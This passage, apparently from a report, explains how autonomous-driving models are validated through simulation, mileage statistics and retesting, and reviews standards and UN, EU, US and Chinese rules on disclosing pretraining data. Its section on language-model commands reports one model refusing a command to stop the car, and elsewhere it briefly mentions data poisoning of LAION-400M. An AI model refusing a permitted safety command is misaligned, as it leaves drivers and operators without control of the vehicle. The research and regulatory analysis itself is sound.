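Closed-loop simulation shows how errors build up, which tests on single images can't do. A car that drifts slightly sees the road from a new angle and may then drift further. Simulators are also the only safe way to repeat a dangerous event thousands of times.

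Such events are rare on the road, so a simulator that copied ordinary traffic would waste most of its time. Developers can make the event happen in every run and correct for this afterwards:

failures per mile = encounters per mile × failures per encounter

Suppose a child runs out between parked cars once in 100,000 miles, and the car fails to stop in one of every 1,000 such encounters (both figures are invented). The car would then fail about once in 100 million miles on the road, but about once in 1,000 simulated encounters.

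Importance sampling extends this idea to many conditions at once. The simulator runs dangerous situations more often than they really occur, and each run i gets a weight to compensate:

failure rate = (1/N) Σᵢ yᵢ p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 if run i failed and 0 if not, p(xᵢ) is how often its conditions occur on the road, and q(xᵢ) is how often they occur in the simulator. The method's main weakness is that p may be wrong. If children actually run out ten times as often as the developer assumed, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The method also misses any hazard that nobody has programmed into the simulator.

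Results from a simulator also may not hold on the road. Mallak and Maalouf list their use of simulation as a limitation, along with their coarse categories, which group all rain together. VISTA's streets look fairly realistic, but the simulator has to reconstruct the view when the car leaves the recorded path. CARLA can draw any view, though its graphics look less like camera footage.

A developer can check a simulator by repeating some of its scenarios on a test track and comparing which ones the car fails, not just how many. If the car fails 8 of 100 scenarios in both places but only two of the failures are the same, engineers who rely on the simulator will study the wrong scenes. The probe from step 3 is a cheaper check. If a probe trained on simulated traffic lights does badly on real ones, while a probe trained on real ones does well, the encoder represents simulated and real lights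 differently. These checks matter most when the simulator and the driving software share a foundation model, as Waymo's do.

Road driving starts with trained operators who can take over. After each intervention, the developer works out, partly by simulation, what the car would have done otherwise. A few driverless cars can follow on easy streets at low speed. Road driving reveals situations that nobody put in the simulator, and it can provide some statistical evidence fairly soon. Waymo uses a human benchmark of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so about 800,000 miles without such a crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Showing a lower death rate would take far longer.

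### How many miles would show that the cars are no deadlier than people?

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked this out with the same formula as for the red lights. If the death rate per mile is F, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / F

They used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so F = 0.0000000109 and n is about 275 million miles. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the latest full-year rate at 1.10, which gives 272 million miles. Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports a national rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, but the full-year figure is the better benchmark because the rate was also lower in the first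 half of 2025 than in the second.

| Human benchmark | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| US, 2013 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| US, 2025 | 1.10 | 272 million |
| US, first half of 2026 | 1.02 | 294 million |
| Arizona, 2025 | 1.50 | 200 million |
| California, 2025 | 1.11 | 270 million |
| Massachusetts, 2025 | 0.57 | 526 million |

These are minimum distances. A single death during testing raises the 272 million miles to about 431 million. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, instead of just showing that it is below the human one, takes 8.8 billion miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation and 8.7 billion at the 2025 rate. Lowering the required confidence to 50%, which carmakers sometimes use for components, would reduce the 272 million miles to 63 million, but few people would accept such weak evidence that a car is safe.

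In 2016, driving the required 272 million miles looked hopeless because a fleet of 100 cars running day and night at 25 mph would have needed more than 12 years. Waymo's fleet now drives about 3.9 million miles a week, enough to cover that distance in 70 weeks, and by June 2026 it had driven 271.3 million miles, almost exactly the required number. But even for a fleet with no deaths, that total can't simply be put into the formula, because the formula rests on three assumptions.

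The miles have to be representative. The state rates in the table differ by a factor of almost three, and a fleet that mostly drives in good weather on city streets can't be compared fairly with all US traffic. Deaths also have to be independent, but one crash can kill several people, and one flood can catch many cars that run the same software. Finally, the software has to stay the same, but Waymo recalled its fleet four times in 2026 for faults in how the cars drove, so its miles come from many versions.

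Experts still disagree about the value of the calculation. In a December 2025 exchange on a system safety mailing list, Phil Koopman called the RAND paper dated and pointed to later work on the limits of such calculations. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that neither the paper's questions nor its answers had dated. He said a Bayesian version of the calculation, which would add prior knowledge to the mileage, would give similar results. He also noted that aerospace researchers had reached the same conclusion as RAND more than 20 years earlier.

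Ladkin's arithmetic is right, but his view that no such demonstration will be possible in the near future now looks too strong for a fleet of Waymo's size, at least for the minimum test. Changes to the software are now a bigger obstacle than the distance the fleet must drive.

### Step 9: Testing again after every change

A new encoder, a distilled copy, another round of fine-tuning or a different camera can each change what the model detects. After any of these changes, the developer has to repeat every step from the probe in step 3 onward. If only the planner changes, the developer can start at step 7.

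Crash data from the road accumulate too slowly to show whether each update is safe. Suppose an update raised Waymo's rate of injury crashes by half, from 0.67 to about 1.0 per million miles. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual significance level, the company would need about 53 million miles, or 14 weeks of driving, and it might well have released another update by then.

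When developers update the model, they should list every scene that the old version handled and the new one doesn't. An update that fixes 30 failures and causes 30 new ones leaves the total score unchanged.

Once engineers have used a failed test scene to improve the model, passing that scene no longer shows how the model handles new ones. Part of the test set should therefore stay hidden from the people who train the model, and someone has to keep adding scenes to that part. Even then, an unsafe version can pass by luck. At 95% confidence, the chance of this is up to 5%, so a developer who keeps submitting unsafe versions will eventually get one through.

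### Do demanding tests cost lives?

People who object to long testing argue that human drivers keep killing people in the meantime. NHTSA estimates that 36,640 people died on US roads in 2025. Kalra and Paddock point out that a driverless car is never drunk, distracted or tired. In the data they used, drunkenness was involved in 41% of fatal crashes, distraction in 10% and tiredness in 2.5%. Regulators already accept delays for other safety technology. *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports that NHTSA has postponed its deadline for automatic emergency braking on new cars by two years, although the agency estimated that the rule would prevent 362 deaths once fully phased in.

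The number of deaths a delay causes depends on whether it holds back one fleet or the whole technology. Waymo's fleet covers about 200 million miles a year, over which human drivers would kill about two people at the national rate. Even if its cars never killed anyone, keeping a fleet of that size off the road for a year would therefore lead to only about two more deaths. But if the delay also set back the spread of the technology by a year, and driverless cars eventually halved road deaths, it would lead to about 18,000 more.

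Requiring 272 million miles before any release would have prevented Waymo from collecting the evidence, because the company covered most of its distance while carrying passengers. This is a strong argument against such a rule. Kalra and Paddock reached a similar conclusion and recommended both new ways of testing and rules that change as the evidence grows.

The argument is much weaker against the tests on pictures and in simulators. While preparing the cars for the road, a carmaker can run the traffic-light probe in days and, with enough computers, the 287,520 simulated drives in less than a day. Finding the scenes takes longer, but the carmaker can reuse most of them for the next model. Skipping these tests would save little time, and a fault they could have found would reach every car in the fleet at once.

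## What do safety standards and regulators ask of pretrained models?

The newest safety standard for AI in cars calls for manufacturers to document their training data, but they can rarely do this for a web-trained encoder they bought or downloaded. Vehicle law seems less strict about this. Regulators in Europe, Britain and China mainly judge how the finished car drives and how well its manufacturer manages safety, and the United States has no federal safety rule for automated driving. The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to disclose web training data, but that duty applies to the companies that make general-purpose models, not to carmakers.

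### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 deals with faults in a car's electrical and electronic systems, such as a flipped memory bit that corrupts an embedding or a programming mistake in the braking software. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could control it. Higher-rated hazards require stricter development and testing. In ordinary software, engineers can trace each safety requirement to the code that meets it and the test that checks it. But an encoder can give red and green lights the same embedding without any fault in the chips or code.

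ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design isn't good enough. Engineers applying it look for conditions that trigger a failure, such as low sun, and for dangerous situations they don't yet know about. Information about the training data would help with that search, because a developer who knew that an encoder had seen few snowy junctions would test those first. A buyer without that information has to search more widely.

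ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends both standards to AI. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies it to a model that estimates a battery's remaining charge, and explains that engineers first have to decide which parts of the system ISO 26262 still covers and which need the new standard. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the work starts with a safety argument and requirements for the AI, followed by data management and model development.

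*Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes this as a shift of attention from the implementation to the data and tools. It also identifies a gap. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. For Level 3 systems, which drive themselves in certain conditions but need a driver ready to take over, nobody has. An invented example shows why this is difficult. The highest acceptable error rate for recognising red lights is:

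p = T / (e × q)

Here T is the number of missed red lights per mile that the carmaker will accept, e is the number of red lights per mile, and q is the chance that nothing else in the car catches the model's mistake. If T is one per 10 million miles, e is 2 per mile and q is one in 1,000, the model can misread at most one red light in 20,000. If q is really one in 100, the limit becomes one in 200,000. The carmaker can't determine q without knowing which mistakes the model shares with the other parts of the car.

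UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, requires the developer to write a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. An independent assessor then checks it for flaws. The standard doesn't set pass marks or prescribe particular tests. A developer could use a web-trained encoder and admit that it doesn't know what is in the training data, but it would have to explain why its other evidence is enough.

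In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues at the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover tried to write such an argument for a car that takes spoken commands through a bought-in language model, but could not complete it. They gave four commercial language models 30 spoken commands for motorways, junctions and car parks, using software that turns the model's answer into vehicle instructions. One model refused a command to stop. Some models answered in less than a tenth of a second, but others took many seconds. The experiment shows that these failures can happen but does not measure how often they would happen on the road. It tested language models rather than image encoders, but the buyer has the same problem with both because it controls neither the data nor the training.

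### Tracing the data behind a bought-in encoder

Suppose a carmaker requires its system to recognise a red light from 78 metres away, the stopping distance from 100 km/h in the earlier example. It needs to specify what training pictures would support this, such as small lamps in rain and at night, and show that it has them. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) describes a process for this at the chipmaker Qualcomm, following ISO/PAS 8800. The process covers collecting, labelling, curating and maintaining a dataset, and includes safety analyses to find hazards caused by gaps in the data. An assessor should then be able to trace the red-light requirement to a particular version of the dataset, the source of its pictures and the people who labelled them.

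Now suppose the carmaker builds on NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5. The image encoder goes back through Cosmos-Reason2 and Qwen3-VL to SigLIP 2, which learned from Google's closed WebLI collection. The carmaker could answer some of the assessor's questions but not others:

| Evidence | Can the carmaker supply it? |
|---|---|
| Where, when and with which cameras it filmed its own footage | Yes |
| How accurately its staff labelled the lights in that footage | Yes |
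| Which version of the weights it used | Yes, with a hash of the file |
| Which earlier models those weights came from | Yes, because their developers published this |
| What driving data NVIDIA added | Only as far as NVIDIA discloses it |
| How many WebLI pictures show a red light, and how many captions mention it | No |
| Which pictures WebLI's filters removed | No, only a general description of the filtering |
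| Whether the finished encoder separates red from green | Yes, by testing it |

The carmaker can measure how the encoder behaves, at least in the conditions it thinks to test, but most of the evidence it lacks is about why the encoder behaves that way. It also can't rule out that somebody tampered with the web pictures before Google collected them.

Publishing the dataset would solve only part of the problem. An open dataset such as LAION-400M lists the web addresses of images, and the images at those addresses change over time, so anyone tracing a model's data years later needs an archived copy.

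ISO 26262 has ways to handle bought-in software, but they fit a web-trained encoder badly. A supplier can develop a component for an assumed use and state its assumptions, which the buyer then checks. SigLIP 2's developers trained a general-purpose encoder, so they had no reason to state assumptions about traffic lights. A buyer can also qualify an existing component by testing it against its specification, but nobody has written a specification of everything an encoder should detect. Finally, the buyer can argue from a long record of safe use, but that record must come from the same component in much the same role, and another carmaker's version of the encoder will have been fine-tuned differently.

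Feakins and colleagues think that choosing the right model and monitoring it in use matter more when the buyer has so little control. That seems right, but choosing is also harder, because the buyer has to compare models without knowing what any of them was trained on.

There are also general standards for data quality. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of standards and regulation, lists the ISO/IEC 5259 series, which covers how to measure and manage data quality for any kind of machine learning. A carmaker could ask a supplier to follow the series by contract, but if it downloads the weights from a public website, there may be no supplier to sign one.

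### The UN rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, in two texts with similar technical content. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before it goes on sale, including EU members, Japan and South Korea. Such a regulation is binding in the countries that apply it, and they recognise each other's approvals, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law firm's overview from shortly before the adoption. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a template for a wider group that includes the United States, China and Canada, and each country decides whether to use it.

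Sources give different dates for when the rules take effect. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that they would enter into force in about a month, while an AI-generated summary in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. January is more likely for Regulation No. 185, because countries normally have six months to object to a new UN regulation.

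An automated driving system must drive at least as well as a competent and careful person. To show this, the manufacturer needs an audited safety management system, a safety case, and results from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer must also monitor its cars after they go on sale, report serious events and store driving data. Japan's representative explained at a session in March that the rules rely more on these elements than on fixed tests with pass marks (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

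None of these descriptions includes a duty to disclose pretraining data. An authority that reviews the safety case could still ask about the data, depending largely on how it interprets the rules. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) describes draft guidance on what evidence to expect, with a revision planned for a meeting in September.

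A separate UN group is working on AI in vehicles. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, the group's draft catalogue from April 2026 lists 23 risks, including poisoned data and distribution shift. The UK proposed adding several more, including poor management of the AI supply chain, which comes closest to the problem of a bought-in encoder. The catalogue is meant to go into a reference document, so it wouldn't bind manufacturers by itself. Another of the group's documents, also summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, treats a retrained system as a new version that must be validated and assessed again. A carmaker that swapped in a newer encoder and retrained its system would have to repeat that work, even if nobody asked what data the new encoder was trained on.

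A data requirement could also come later. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the UN's working group on automated driving has asked for permission to draft at least two rounds of amendments to the new rules, with final drafts due by January 2029.

### Europe and the UK

The EU already had approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The rules, published in the EU's legal database, EUR-Lex, cover the manufacturer's safety management, the traffic scenarios it has to consider, the validation of its simulators, and the data it must report once the cars are in use. They apply to the driving system and the manufacturer and don't cover the web data used to pretrain an encoder.

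The AI Act deals with training data much more directly, but vehicles covered by EU type-approval law are largely exempt from its data requirements. For high-risk AI systems in fields such as hiring, the Act requires training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also consider where the data came from. For vehicles, the European Commission only has to take these requirements into account when it writes future rules about AI.

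The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models could affect a car's supply chain. Article 53 requires the provider of such a model to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's template for this summary includes the main datasets and, for scraped data, the top 10% of web domains by volume of content, with a shorter list for small companies. A carmaker might learn from the summary that many pictures came from online shops, but not how many showed a traffic light or whether the captions named the light's colour.

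An encoder may not count as a general-purpose model. The main criteria in the Commission's 2025 guidelines are whether training took more than 10²³ computing operations and whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. The duty therefore probably applies to Qwen3-VL, which generates text, but not to SigLIP 2, which produces only embeddings.

Article 53 also requires providers to tell companies that build on their models what type of data they used, where it came from and how they curated it. These details would help a carmaker more than the public summary would. However, providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply them unless the model poses a systemic risk. Alibaba released Qwen3-VL under an open licence, so the exemption may well apply to one of the few supply chains that outsiders can trace.

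The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for the finished vehicle to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each vehicle the government authorises as self-driving has a company that is legally responsible for how it drives. The Act itself sets no requirement for pretraining data and leaves much of the detail to later regulations. The responsible company commits an offence if it withholds safety information or gives false safety information. This could apply to a company that hid a known weakness in its encoder, but a company that has never seen the pretraining dataset can't disclose what is in it.

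### The United States and China

In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, and no authority approves a vehicle model before it goes on sale. The standards cover equipment such as brakes and lights, but not how well an automated system drives. In May 2026, Inside Global Tech noted that no federal safety rule for automated driving was in force.

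A company whose vehicle doesn't meet the standards, for instance because it has no steering wheel, can apply for an exemption. Techdirt's *Musk’s Robotaxis Under Investigation For Dodging Safety Standards* (2026), an opinion piece, reports that Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox obtained one in the summer, while NHTSA is investigating Tesla for deploying its Cybercab in Austin without going through the process. A company could resolve such an exemption case without discussing its training data.

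Federal regulators mostly act on driving software after a problem occurs. Companies have to report certain crashes, and NHTSA can seek a recall if it finds a safety defect, whatever the cause. It can demand documents during an investigation, so questions about pretraining could come up then, but the ordinary process doesn't require companies to keep records that would answer them.

The UN template doesn't change this by itself. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country in the agreement is expected to start the process of adopting the rules, but can decide against adopting them and give its reasons. The current trend is towards lighter regulation. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a January request for comments on "vestigial" standards, meaning ones that may no longer serve a useful safety purpose.

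China has set more detailed requirements than the UN. It issued two mandatory standards in the summer of 2026. The first is GB 47955-2026 (Zhang, *China issues mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems*, 2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers systems that help a driver keep to one lane, change lanes or follow a navigation route. Global Times' *China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026) lists requirements for the systems' functions, data recording, interaction with the driver, and user training. The recorded data would help investigators after a crash, but it wouldn't show them how the model learned.

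The second standard, GB 44721-2026, covers Level 3 cars and Level 4 cars, which need no driver within set areas. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* describes three kinds of check: an assessment of the company, a review of its safety case and confirmatory tests. The standard also has a common set of test scenarios, which the UN rules leave open. One weakness is that manufacturers can train for these scenarios. Published descriptions of the standard mention no requirement for pretraining data.

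### Aviation and medicine ask about the data

The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, published guidance on machine learning in 2024 that would be hard to meet with an encoder trained on web data. To follow it, a developer has to establish where its data came from, trace them through every processing step, and show that they are complete and representative of the intended operating conditions. A developer could do this for runway pictures taken from its own aircraft, but not for the web-scraped dataset WebLI, because it can't see the pictures and most of them have nothing to do with flying.

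In its January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices with AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers that used a pretrained model to specify the dataset it was pretrained on and explain how they obtained the model. The FDA also asks how well the development and test data represent the patients who will use the device. But a manufacturer could answer the question about pretraining by naming a web-scraped dataset such as WebLI, without knowing how many X-rays it contains.

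Both documents are guidance rather than fixed legal requirements, but they show that regulators can ask about pretraining data before approving a product. This is easier in aviation and medicine because the tasks are often narrower than city driving and regulators already review detailed technical files.

### Should the law require disclosure?

People who prefer to regulate outcomes argue that a car must stop for a person crossing the road, whatever data its encoder was trained on. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads research on safe autonomy there, praised the UN rules for being technology neutral. A rule about captions could be out of date as soon as developers stop using captions. It could also push carmakers towards encoders trained only on their own footage, even though Mallak and Maalouf's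 experiment suggests that web pretraining helps a car in unfamiliar surroundings.

A model's training data also don't fully predict its behaviour. An encoder can learn red from other objects, so a regulator who rejected a model because of its training captions might reject one that recognises red lights well.

The argument for disclosing training data is that outcome tests are limited. Measuring a death rate takes so many miles of driving that the developer may replace the encoder before the measurement is complete. Image tests are much faster, but their results are hard to interpret without knowing what the model was trained on. A model may score well in fog only because its training data included plenty of fog, and that score gives little reason to trust it in untested conditions.

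In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, called the UN rules the beginning of a framework and not a definitive validation of the technology. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the FIA's expert had argued at an earlier UN meeting for transparency about AI so that consumers know what they are getting. This request is broader than asking for access to training data, and a list of web domains would probably mean little to a car buyer.

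Public disclosure also has drawbacks. Developers want to protect trade secrets and may fear copyright claims over scraped pictures. Disclosure can also create a security risk, since Carlini and colleagues' attack on LAION-400M relied on the dataset's public list of image URLs.

Giving an assessor confidential access to the training data would avoid most of these problems. The assessor needs only a random sample of captions to estimate how often captions name the colour of a traffic light. The model's developer could draw the sample and let the assessor check the method. The result would show where to test the car hardest, but it shouldn't decide whether the car passes. This works only if the developer cooperates, and a company that releases its weights for free has little reason to.

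Disclosing which earlier models a system was built from would be even easier, and it wouldn't require revealing any training data. Several manufacturers may unknowingly use encoders with the same origin. If researchers found a serious flaw in SigLIP 2, a regulator without these disclosures would have to ask every manufacturer whether its cars were affected, and some might not know.
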